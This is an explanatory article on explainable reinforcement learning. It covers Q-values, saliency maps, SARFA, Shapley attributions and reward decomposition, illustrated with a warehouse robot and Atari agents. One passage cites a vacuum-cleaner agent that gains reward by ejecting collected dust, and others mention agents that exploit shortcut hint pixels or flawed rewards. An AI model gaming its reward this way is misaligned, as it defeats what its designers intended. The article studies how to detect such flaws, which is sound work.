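# Human-Readable and Technical Explanations in Explainable Reinforcement Learning

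## What there is to explain in a trained agent

Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Engineers have used it to play Go and video games and to control robots. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adds data-centre cooling and drone navigation. The resulting agents can perform very well even when their developers struggle to explain why they act as they do. Research on this problem is fairly young. Its first survey, Puiutta and Veith's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), lists its selected methods in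 one small table.

### States, actions and rewards

At each step, the agent receives a description of its surroundings, called the state, and picks one of the available actions. It then receives a new state and a number called the reward. Gajcin and colleagues, for example, use a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. The state is a list of 38 features, including the number of bikes at each of five stations, the weather and the type of day. An action is an order to move up to ten bikes from one station to another. The designer chose a reward that deducts 100 for each unit of shortage and 0.01 for each bike moved, so the agent scores higher if it moves many bikes to prevent one shortage.

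What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step contributes 8.1. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s now and follows its policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best possible policy has no need to look ahead, as Barto points out in *Reinforcement Learning*: it compares the numbers and takes the action with the highest.

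Q-values come out of experience. In Q-learning, a method from 1989, the agent starts from rough guesses and corrects them after every step:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. After enough repetitions the estimates settle, leaving one number per action. The procedure does not record which experiences or considerations produced that number.

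### A robot at a junction

In an invented example, a warehouse robot carrying a parcel reaches a junction between a short aisle, where a person is standing, and a long one. Its reward has three parts: points for delivery, a deduction for time and a deduction for collisions.

| Option | Delivery | Time | Collision | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short aisle, person present | +9.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 |
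| Long aisle | +8.6 | −2.1 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Short aisle, nobody there | +9.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 7.8 |

When the person is there, the robot takes the long aisle because the long aisle's Q-value, 6.3, is higher than the short aisle's, 5.0. When nobody is there, the short aisle's collision term shrinks to −0.2, which raises its Q-value to 7.8, so the robot takes that aisle.

The −3.0 is an average over possible futures and does not mean that the robot will hit anyone. If the penalty for a collision were 30 points, −3.0 would correspond to a one-in-ten chance of a collision, ignoring discounting. An ordinary agent has only the last column of the table. It has the three terms separately only if a designer has trained it to keep them apart.

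### Why the policy is hard to read

For a small enough problem, the policy could be a table with one row per state, which anyone could look up. But the table quickly becomes too large as features are added. If each of the 38 bike-sharing features took only two values, the table would need about 275 billion rows. Engineers therefore use a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, to compute Q-values or action probabilities from the state. Reinforcement learning with such a network is called "deep" reinforcement learning.

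A developer can print every weight in the network and repeat every multiplication, but the weights work jointly. No single weight has to represent "person in the aisle", and no line states that the robot avoids people. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) attributes this opacity to the network's large number of parameters. In a game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) says that the DeepMind researcher David Silver reportedly had no insight into the move either until he went through the program's calculations. Most people who encounter such a system lack the access and training he needed to do that.

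### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

Neural networks that classify things are also opaque, and many explanation methods were first developed for them. A classifier learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as X-ray images labelled by doctors, and then classifies each new image separately. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that one can treat an agent the same way, with the state as the input and the action as the label, and many methods do this. The analogy holds for a question such as "which parts of the state affected this action?", but it fails in two places.

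Dazeley and colleagues stress that an agent's decisions are linked over time. The agent meets a state only because of what it did in the state before, and it acts for the sake of states it has not reached yet. Barto describes agents that forgo immediate reward because an action "sets the stage" for a larger one later. The robot makes this kind of choice at the junction. The long aisle is worse for time and slightly worse for delivery, but the robot takes it because of something that might happen further down the short one. Highlighting the person in the robot's camera image would show what mattered at the junction but not why. When a delivery succeeds after two hundred decisions, it is also unclear which of them earned the reward. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, count this credit-assignment problem among the reasons why explanation research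 has favoured classifiers. They also point out that an agent's choices determine what it experiences. A robot that avoids occupied aisles, for example, learns little about them.

A reinforcement learning agent also trains without labels for the correct action. In the textbook by Barto and Sutton, the learner "is not told which actions to take" and has to find out by trying them. The reward evaluates the action the agent took but doesn't show whether another would have been better. A high return also doesn't show that the agent does what its designer wanted. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a vacuum cleaner that earns a high reward by ejecting the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning. Someone who investigates a classifier's mistake usually knows from the label that there was a mistake, but with an agent, the reader may need the explanation to find out whether anything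 is wrong.

### Content and form

A technical explanation is stated in the agent's own quantities, such as "Q is 6.3 for the long aisle and 5.0 for the short one," and interpreting it takes some knowledge of machine learning. A human-readable explanation is stated in words, events or rules that a person without that knowledge can follow, such as "The robot took the long aisle because someone was standing in the short one."

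Those two examples differ in content (the information they carry) and in form (how they present it), and either can change without the other. "The robot chose the action that maximises expected return" is a grammatical English sentence, but its content is purely technical and a warehouse worker would learn nothing from it. The three reward terms in the table could also appear as a bar chart, or as the remark that the long way round takes some extra time and carries much less risk of a collision. Puiutta and Veith make a related distinction between extracting the necessary information from a model and presenting it so that laypeople can understand it.

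Rewording an explanation can easily seem to add information when it doesn't. For *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) wrote two explanations for each of several robot actions, one with a Q-value and one with a probability of success. A robot looking for a table moved right either because that action had a Q-value of 0.621 or because it had an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. One of their methods for calculating such percentages divides the Q-value by the total reward for finishing the task, takes half the base-10 logarithm, adds 1 and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If finishing the task is worth 1, this method converts a Q-value of 0.621 to 0.897, so the percentage is the same Q-value on a more familiar scale. Calling it a "probability" is also loose, because a discounted Q-value falls with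 the number of steps left as well as with the risk of failure.

In another scenario, a robot on an island moved east with a Q-value of −0.411, or a 65.6% probability of reaching its goal. A negative number has no logarithm, so this percentage must have come from the other method that Cruz and colleagues used, in which the robot stores its past moves and calculates what share of them belonged to successful runs. This percentage gives the reader new information about how past runs went, although the two percentages look alike on the page.

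### Scope, timing and two standards

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the robot just took the long aisle, while a global explanation covers the whole policy, such as the rule that the robot takes the short aisle unless someone is in it. Explanations are also commonly classified by timing. A post-hoc explanation is produced for an opaque agent after training, while an intrinsic explanation comes from an agent built to be readable from the start, such as one whose policy is a small decision tree.

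Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the agent does and what causes it to do so. An explanation can predict the agent's behavior correctly and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose everyone in the warehouse wears a yellow vest and the network responds to yellow. The rule "avoid aisles with people in them" would predict every choice the robot makes there, but it would fail when a visitor entered without a vest. Milani and colleagues warn in particular against plausible explanations that are not grounded in the agent's decision process, because these can increase people's trust without justifying it.

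Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader can understand an explanation and use it. It depends on the reader as much as on the text. Krajna and colleagues illustrate this with a man with lung trouble who lives near a waste incinerator. To understand why he is ill, someone who knows his address but nothing about incinerators needs to hear what the particles do to the lungs, while someone who already knows the danger needs only the address. Researchers test fidelity mostly by comparing explanations with the agent's behaviour, and comprehensibility mostly by giving people questions or tasks.

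### Who reads the explanations

Developers want to find faults before an agent goes into use. The yellow vest example shows one such fault, reliance on a spurious correlation, which Gajcin and Dusparic list among the problems a developer should catch. Developers' views of the existing methods are less well documented. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) describes practitioners' expectations as largely unclear and reports interviews with ten of them, from fields as different as game design and wind farms.

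Domain experts, such as doctors who receive treatment suggestions, know the task but often know little about the algorithm. They need to judge whether a recommendation makes sense by the standards of their field before they act on it.

Operators work with the system day to day and have less time. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (2023) describes pulp-mill operators who receive recommended actions and may accept or reject them. They would likely ask why the system recommended this action over the one they preferred. In *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022), operators wanted short texts that they could check against their own understanding of the process, and some might never consult the agent. Data scientists in the same study were fairly open to black boxes if these had undergone substantial statistical checks or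 post-hoc analysis. Both studies concern industrial machine learning in general, but the difference between operators and data scientists probably applies to trained agents too.

Members of the public may have had no say in whether the system is used. A person standing in an aisle with a robot wants to know whether it will stop. Someone affected by an automated decision wants to know whether it was fair and what would have changed it.

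Existing methods serve these groups unevenly. Gajcin and Dusparic classified the main methods by intended audience in a twelve-row table, and nine of the rows were for developers or experts only. Four years later, Gajcin and colleagues still wrote that most methods target developers.

### What the field has tried to explain

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), the most recent large survey, covers more than 250 papers and sorts them by what each method explains and how. It divides what is explained into three categories.

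| Target | The question in the warehouse | Main approaches | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | How does the robot choose aisles in general? | Readable policies, summaries of behaviour, readable descriptions of the task, visual analysis | 176 |
| Action | Why the long aisle just now? | Features of the state that mattered, outcomes the agent expects | 90 |
| Sequence | Which moments made this delivery late? | Comparison with an alternative run, the most important steps | 13 |

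The "how" in this scheme is the way a method produces its explanation, which is separate from the explanation's form. For example, a method that works out expected outcomes can display them as bars or as a sentence. Earlier surveys divided the field differently. Puiutta and Veith classified methods by scope and timing. Milani and colleagues distinguished explanations of the features behind an action, the training process and long-term behaviour. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) grouped methods by whether they explain the agent model, reward, state or task.

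Sequences have received the least attention, with only 13 works, even though they distinguish an agent from a classifier. Saulières suspects that this reflects the influence of classifier research, where an explanation covers either one decision or the whole model. The count of 176 is somewhat inflated because it includes roughly thirty works that mainly pursued something other than explanation, often better performance, but happen to yield a readable policy or task description. The survey covers papers only up to 2024, so its counts leave out two years of work with language models.

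## Saliency maps and feature attribution

The most direct way to explain an action is to point to the parts of the state that affected it. Feature attribution scores each part, or feature, by its influence on the network's output. When the state is an image, a saliency map shows these scores as colour over the image. Anyone can see which patches are bright, but interpreting the brightness takes training, because its meaning depends on which output the method measures and how.

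Early saliency maps for agents used gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found such maps hard to interpret, partly because these pixel changes may not resemble anything that could appear on the screen. Instead, they removed information from one region at a time and measured how the output changed.

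### Blurring part of the frame

The agents in this work play Atari games. Each agent's network outputs a raw score for every action, which determines the policy, and an estimate of the total future reward. The method has four steps.

1. Pick a point in the current frame I and mix the frame with a blurred copy of itself, A. The mask M is largest at the chosen point and fades with distance:

   I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

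2. Run the network again with I′ in place of I, leaving all earlier frames as they were.

3. Score the change in the action scores π, and separately the change in the value estimate V:

   policy saliency = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

   value saliency = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

4. Repeat for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs on an 80-by-80 frame, and stretch the grid of scores over the image.

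Blurring the ball in Pong gives the network less precise information about the ball's position. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges and a colour that might affect the network's output.

While a strong Pong agent lined up its winning shot, its saliency maps highlighted almost nothing except its own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues had first thought, from watching it play, that the agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then shot towards the top. After seeing the maps, they inferred that it had learned a precise series of moves that beats this one, fully predictable opponent. They do not report testing this idea against a different opponent. In Ms. Pac-Man, a weak agent's maps showed no response to the ghosts, which led the researchers to look at the reward and notice that the agent received no penalty for getting caught.

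The best evidence for the method comes from agents with a known flaw. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert's moves and added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that revealed the expert's most likely action. These pixels were the same kind of shortcut as the yellow vests in the warehouse. Control agents received random hint pixels. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by their play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games. The maps also helped 31 students compare two Breakout agents. From video alone, 35.5% judged the control agent's strategy more robust, and with the maps 58.1% did.

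### Scoring the choice

The policy formula in step 3 adds up changes across all actions. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that this highlights features that have nothing to do with the action the agent took. In one of their chess positions, the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the plan, but the formula highlights it because removing it changes the value of every move. An alternative by Iyer and colleagues, which scores only the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, also highlights White's queen.

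The opposite error occurs with the warehouse robot. Deleting the person from the state raises the short aisle's Q-value from 5.0 to 7.8 and leaves the long aisle's at 6.3, so the robot would switch from the long aisle to the short one. A score based on the chosen action's Q-value would still give the person an importance of 6.3 − 6.3 = 0.

Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts the Q-values to probabilities with a softmax, which makes an action's share depend on its rivals:

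P(long) = e^6.3 / (e^6.3 + e^5.0) ≈ 0.79

Without the person, the same calculation with 7.8 in place of 5.0 gives about 0.18. The fall, Δp ≈ 0.60, measures how much the feature supports this choice.

SARFA then checks whether the deletion also reshuffles the remaining actions. It takes a softmax over every action except the chosen one, before and after the deletion, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two. D is 0 when the distributions match and grows as they differ. The final score S is a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

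K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The robot has only one other action, so D is 0, K is 1 and the person's score is about 0.75. For comparison, suppose the state also includes a low-battery warning, and deleting it would raise both Q-values by 2.

| Deleted feature | Q-values afterwards (long, short) | Drop in the chosen Q-value | Greydanus formula, applied to Q-values | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
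| Person | 6.3, 7.8 | 0 | 3.9 | 0.75 |
| Battery warning | 8.3, 7.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Only SARFA separates the feature that decides the route from the one that doesn't.

The formula does not quite match its stated purpose. Puri and colleagues write that a feature should score low if deleting it changes the expected rewards of actions other than the chosen one. Deleting the person changes only the expected reward of the short aisle, which the robot did not choose, yet the person scores 0.75. If the robot could also wait, with a Q-value of 4.0 whether or not the aisle is occupied, deleting the person would also shift the balance between waiting and the short aisle. The person's score would then drop to about 0.66, although the person would still be the whole reason for the detour. The softmax is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten would not change the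 robot's choices, but it would cut the person's score from 0.75 to 0.13. A SARFA score is therefore only informative when compared with other scores for the same agent.

On 100 chess puzzles, SARFA was better than the two older formulas at finding the pieces that experts had marked as important, and its maps helped chess players solve puzzles. Puri and colleagues list several limitations. Their version deletes pieces, so it can't show that an empty square mattered, and some deletions create impossible positions. SARFA also tests features one at a time. If two people stand in the short aisle, deleting either one leaves the aisle occupied and the robot's choice unchanged, so SARFA highlights neither person.

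### Sharing credit among features

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game, address this last problem. Imagine revealing the features one by one in a random order and noting how much the output changes each time. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. With n features in a set F,

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

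where the sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out feature i, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. With two people in the aisle, whichever one the order reveals first gets the credit, so each ends up with half. The values always add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.

v(C) is difficult to compute because a trained network needs a complete state. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) averages the probability of the action over all the states the agent visits that share the known features, weighting each state by how often the agent is in it. A common alternative keeps the known features and draws the others from any visited state, as if the features were independent.

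The robot that responds only to yellow vests shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that on half of its visits to the junction it finds someone in the short aisle, always in a yellow vest. When someone is there, the probability of taking the long aisle rises from 0.5 with no features known to 1 with all of them known, leaving 0.5 to divide among the features. Beechey and colleagues' average gives the person and the vest 0.25 each, because they always occur together and knowing about one is as informative as knowing about the other. The alternative gives the vest 0.5 and the person 0.

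Beechey and colleagues prefer the first average because the alternative can feed the network combinations that never occur, for which its output may mean little. But a visitor without a vest is one such combination, and a developer would learn of the danger only from the alternative. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may depend on the user, who has to understand the assumption to read the numbers correctly.

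Beechey and colleagues also separate three things that a Shapley value can explain: the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and a prediction of the outcome. In one example, a self-driving car follows a road sign to the right. The direction on the sign gets credit for the turn but none for the outcome, because the road to the left is equally long. In another, an agent plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw. In the position they examine, the agent has to block a line or lose. The two squares its opponent holds get the most credit for the outcome, because the agent might fail to block without knowing about them. Every square gets zero credit for the prediction, because the predicted result is a draw whatever the board looks like. A Shapley analysis of the value estimate alone would therefore suggest that nothing on the board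 mattered. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier applications of Shapley values to agents did not explain outcomes at all.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute, because each additional feature doubles the number of feature sets to evaluate. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to estimate the output for any set of known features and another to predict all of a state's Shapley values at once. They prove that the results are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution. Training usually falls short of that solution, so the attributions contain errors, and the networks that produce them are also opaque.

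Images are harder still, because they contain thousands of pixels and a single pixel explains little. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a network to compress several Atari frames into 16 numbers, then calculates Shapley values for those numbers. This makes the calculation manageable but loses the meaning of the features. A reader who sees a tall bar for "feature 13" cannot tell whether that feature represents a ghost or a wall. The same analysis is easy to read in a moon-landing game whose state consists of eight named quantities. Vertical speed had the most influence on all three agents trained for that game. One Ms. Pac-Man agent repeated a single action throughout, and its attributions were correctly close to zero.

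Another problem is that Qian and colleagues' formula for agents that always pick one action averages the numbers that label the actions. This makes sense for two opposite actions labelled −1 and +1, but Ms. Pac-Man has nine commands, and the average of commands 2 and 8 is command 5, which may be unrelated to either. ReShap also produces readable imitations of its agents, but it doesn't use the attributions to train them.

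### Testing claims about the maps

In the Pong example, a whole strategy is inferred from a bright paddle. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers check such inferences. From a pool of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 took a salient region to be what the agent was focusing on, and 40 offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is unclear what observation could disprove this.

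Atrey and colleagues recommend putting each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Such a claim predicts what should happen when someone changes the game. Blurring pixels is a poor test because it produces images that the game never would. The researchers used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which they could move any object and have the game draw the new screen. If the agent has learned the concept named in the claim, saliency should follow the objects to their new positions. The researchers ran three case studies on two agents, using gradient maps, blur maps and maps that mask whole objects.

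In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this interpretation by shifting the wall sideways and mirroring it, sometimes together with the ball and paddle. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right, and mirroring the whole scene did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's salience therefore depended on its position as well as on its being a tunnel.

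In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. One explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to familiar routes. To test this, researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, but the score stayed about as salient as before. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were statistically insignificant. The maps correctly showed that the score influenced the agent, but they looked much the same whether the agent was playing normally or dying early.

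The third claim was that the Amidar agent watched for nearby enemies, based on enemies seeming brighter on the saliency maps when they came close. The data mostly did not show this pattern. Over 1,000 frames, the absolute correlation between distance and saliency was below 0.3 for all five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, it was below 0.07.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "exploratory", meaning they can suggest a hypothesis about an agent, but confirming it takes an experiment or other evidence. This recommendation seems right, though the case studies are stronger evidence against how the maps are interpreted than against the maps themselves. The Breakout test assumes that an agent that aims at tunnels will treat all tunnels alike, but an agent that has only dug on one side may not have learned to do so. Its map could then accurately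 show what the network responds to, and the mistake would be to describe that as "tunnels" in general.

### Randomising the network

A different test is needed to check whether a map reflects the network at all. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrawing the map each time. Randomising the weights removes what the network learned, so the map should change a lot. For some methods it hardly changed, so those maps can't be showing what the classifier learned.

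Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran this test on agents for four games, with 1,000 states per game. They compared five methods that alter the input, including SARFA and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, and randomised the output layer first. Most of the maps changed considerably, but the blur maps changed little when only the output layer was random. This is a serious fault because that layer most directly affects the choice of action. Huber and colleagues traced the fault by changing one part of the method at a time. Blacking out regions instead of blurring them made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions made the maps far more dependent on the weights. This result supports Puri and colleagues' objection to the original formula with evidence from the network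 itself, whereas the chess comparison only showed that SARFA's maps agree with human experts.

A method that passes this test can still highlight the wrong pixels, so Huber and colleagues added an insertion test. It starts from a fully hidden frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, the most salient first. If the map is right, the network's output for the original action should recover quickly. They tracked the action's Q-value, which largely reflects how good the situation is, and its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the alternatives.

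No method did well throughout. SARFA was generally best at finding what affected the agent's choice of move, while blacking out patches of the image was best at finding what affected the value of the situation. For example, the in-game score is a good indicator of how the game is going but may not help the agent choose a move. The other methods regularly highlighted the score, while SARFA did not in any of the maps the researchers looked at.

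The results also depended on how the test hid the pixels. With black pixels in Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA scored 1.7 for the advantage, against 0.06 for a random map. With random pixels, it scored −0.74, against −0.22 for the random map. SARFA had used black patches to make its maps. When the researchers switched it to blurring, its score rose to 1.12 with random pixels and fell to about the level of a random map with black pixels. The test therefore partly measures whether the mapping method and the evaluation alter the image in the same way. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, describes the same weakness in tests of image classifiers, where the outcome depends on the size of the hidden regions, what replaces them and which output the researchers measure.

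### Replies and recent work

Defenders of saliency maps can point to the hint pixels, where the maps exposed a flaw that was invisible in the agents' play. They have also tried to make the use of maps less anecdotal. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses saliency quantitatively and presents this as a step from an exploratory tool to a systematic instrument. It cites earlier work in which agents' saliency in Atari games moved closer to where people look as training went on and performance improved. Measuring many frames prevents researchers from picking a few striking ones, but it doesn't establish what the agent uses a salient region for. The Amidar score stayed salient on average over 50 runs while the agent's performance dropped sharply.

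*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) is more sceptical about the hint pixels, because Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the one case where they had put the answer into the image themselves. For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the true reason for a decision, so there is nothing to check the map against. The paper proposes comparing explanations with the actual mechanism of a differentiable Atari console, whose workings are complex but completely known. However, the console is designed rather than trained, so a method that succeeds on it could still fail on a learned policy.

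## Splitting expected reward into parts

A saliency map can show that the person in the short aisle affected the robot's choice, but not what the robot predicted would happen there. An ordinary Q-value doesn't show this either, because it combines all the expected reward into a single total. Reward decomposition trains the agent to estimate the parts of that total separately.

### One estimate for each kind of reward

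Designers often write a reward as a sum, like the warehouse robot's three terms, but the agent normally receives only the total. With reward decomposition, it receives every term in a reward vector, with one entry per type. The agent then learns a separate Q-function, Q_c, for each type c. Because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, the ordinary Q-value is still available:

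Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over all types c

The agent chooses the action with the highest total, as before.

The parts only make sense together if they all describe the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues found in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* that an earlier algorithm, HRA, breaks this condition. Its developers wanted faster learning, not explanations, and it trains each part as if that part alone would control the agent from the next step on. In Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, the HRA agent reached the square next to the treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure ends the game, so the Q-values for that move included only the treasure reward. For every other move, the treasure Q-value included the reward for fetching the treasure later and the gold Q-value included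 the reward for fetching the gold later, so walking into the wall appeared to earn both.

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead adapted an algorithm for teams of agents, which they call drQ. It first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state s′, then updates every part on the assumption that the agent will take that action:

new Q_c(s, a) = old Q_c(s, a) + α × [r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a⁺) − old Q_c(s, a)]

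They prove that each part converges to its correct value under the best policy when the values are stored in a table, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks. In Cliffworld, which is small enough to solve exactly, a simple network learned parts very close to the true values, while HRA's stayed far off.

### The smallest sufficient reason

To explain why an agent preferred one action to another, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the parts of one from the parts of the other. They call the result a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. For the robot at the junction with a person in the short aisle, it looks like this:

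| | Delivery | Time | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long aisle | +8.6 | −2.1 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Short aisle | +9.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 |
| Difference | −0.4 | −1.1 | +2.8 | +1.3 |

The subtraction matters because a large term can have little effect on the choice. Delivery is by far the largest term for both aisles, but the robot can expect most of that reward whichever aisle it takes. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) measure a term's influence by removing it from the total and seeing how far the preferred action shifts. Without the delivery term, the robot would still take the long aisle (−2.3 versus −4.0 for the short one), but without the collision term it would take the short aisle (8.0 versus 6.5 for the long one).

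Three bars are easy to read, but some agents have many more types of reward. One that played the video game Dota 2 had over ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the differences needed to justify the agent's choice. They calculate it in four steps.

1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. For the long aisle, d = 0.4 + 1.1 = 1.5.

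2. Find the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more than d. The collision term is enough on its own, since 2.8 > 1.5. This set is called MSX⁺.

3. Add up MSX⁺ without its smallest member. Here that leaves v = 2.8 − 2.8 = 0.

4. Find the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than v, preferring larger ones. This set, MSX⁻, shows why every reason in MSX⁺ is necessary. For the robot it contains only time, at 1.1.

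In words, the robot took the long aisle because of the lower expected cost of collisions, even though the trip takes longer.

The length of the explanation depends on how the designer divided the reward. Suppose the collision term were split into harm to people and damage to goods, each with an advantage of 1.4. Neither would exceed 1.5 alone, so MSX⁺ would contain both. Then v would be 1.4, and MSX⁻ would have to include both time and delivery to exceed it. The explanation would list all four terms, even though the robot and its choice would be the same.

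The reader also has to understand the names of the parts. In a moon-landing game, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an agent close to the ground fired its engine almost entirely because of rewards for low speed and closeness to the landing pad. These are "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning. The crash penalty had little effect on the decision, even though the game is really about avoiding a crash. This is useful to a developer, who may want to change the balance, but "shaping reward for distance" explains very little to a layperson.

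### When the reward arrives

Splitting reward by type doesn't show when the reward is expected. The robot's −3.0 for collisions could refer to the next few seconds or to the end of the trip. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) divides the Q-value by time instead. Its method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, gives the network N + 1 outputs for each action rather than one. The first N are the expected discounted rewards at each of the next N steps, and the last covers all later rewards. The outputs add up to the Q-value.

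The paper's example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The discount factor is 0.95.

| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn the drone 4 points, and it chooses the lower one only because most of that route's points come sooner. The Q-values alone make the lower route seem to offer slightly more.

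Each output needs its own training target, because many different sequences have the same sum. When Towers and colleagues trained a network on the total alone, it did not learn the right sequence. They instead compared the first output with the reward the agent receives, the second with the discounted first output one step later, and so on. A designer can look further ahead without adding outputs by making each output cover several steps. Six outputs of five steps each cover 30 steps, but a reader can no longer tell when within each five-step group a reward is expected.

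Towers and colleagues used this to examine the rewards that agents for several Atari games expected over the next 40 steps. A Space Invaders agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps and a Breakout agent about every 15, which fits how often each can hit an alien or a brick. The agents were trained on rewards capped at 1, so an expected reward of 0.8 at a given step means an 80% chance of scoring at that step. In Space Invaders, the next two rewards appeared as sharp peaks, while the third and fourth were spread over several steps because their timing was less certain. Expected rewards can't be read as probabilities when rewards differ in size, because an expected reward of 1 could be a certain point or a one-in-ten chance of 10 points.

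Comparing the reward forecasts for two actions shows how long the choice between them matters. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the forecast for firing showed a reward slightly sooner than the forecast for waiting, after which the two converged. The agent would probably have fired a moment later anyway. Towers and colleagues also made a saliency map for each future reward. In one Breakout frame, the map for the next step highlighted the ball, and the map for 40 steps ahead put more weight on the bricks. The only support they give is that the maps match what a person would expect, which is the kind of evidence Atrey and colleagues criticised.

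None of these forecasts shows where the reward comes from, and reading them takes some expertise. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) describes all three uses as meant for people with a strong understanding of reinforcement learning and adds summaries written by a language model for everyone else.

### What the methods require

Splitting by type requires a reward that is a sum of meaningful types, and the agent has to learn a separate estimate for each, which is harder than learning a single total. When MacGlashan and colleagues added separate estimates to a widely used algorithm in the simplest way, performance dropped significantly, and they needed two further changes to the training to recover it.

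Splitting by time needs no named types, but it requires retraining an existing agent. Towers and colleagues trained a new network first on the old agent's recorded play and choices, then on the new network's own play. This took about seven hours on one graphics processor. The new agents scored about as well as the old ones. In Breakout, for example, they scored 399 points against 387. The forecasts explain the new agent, so they apply to the old one only as far as the two are alike.

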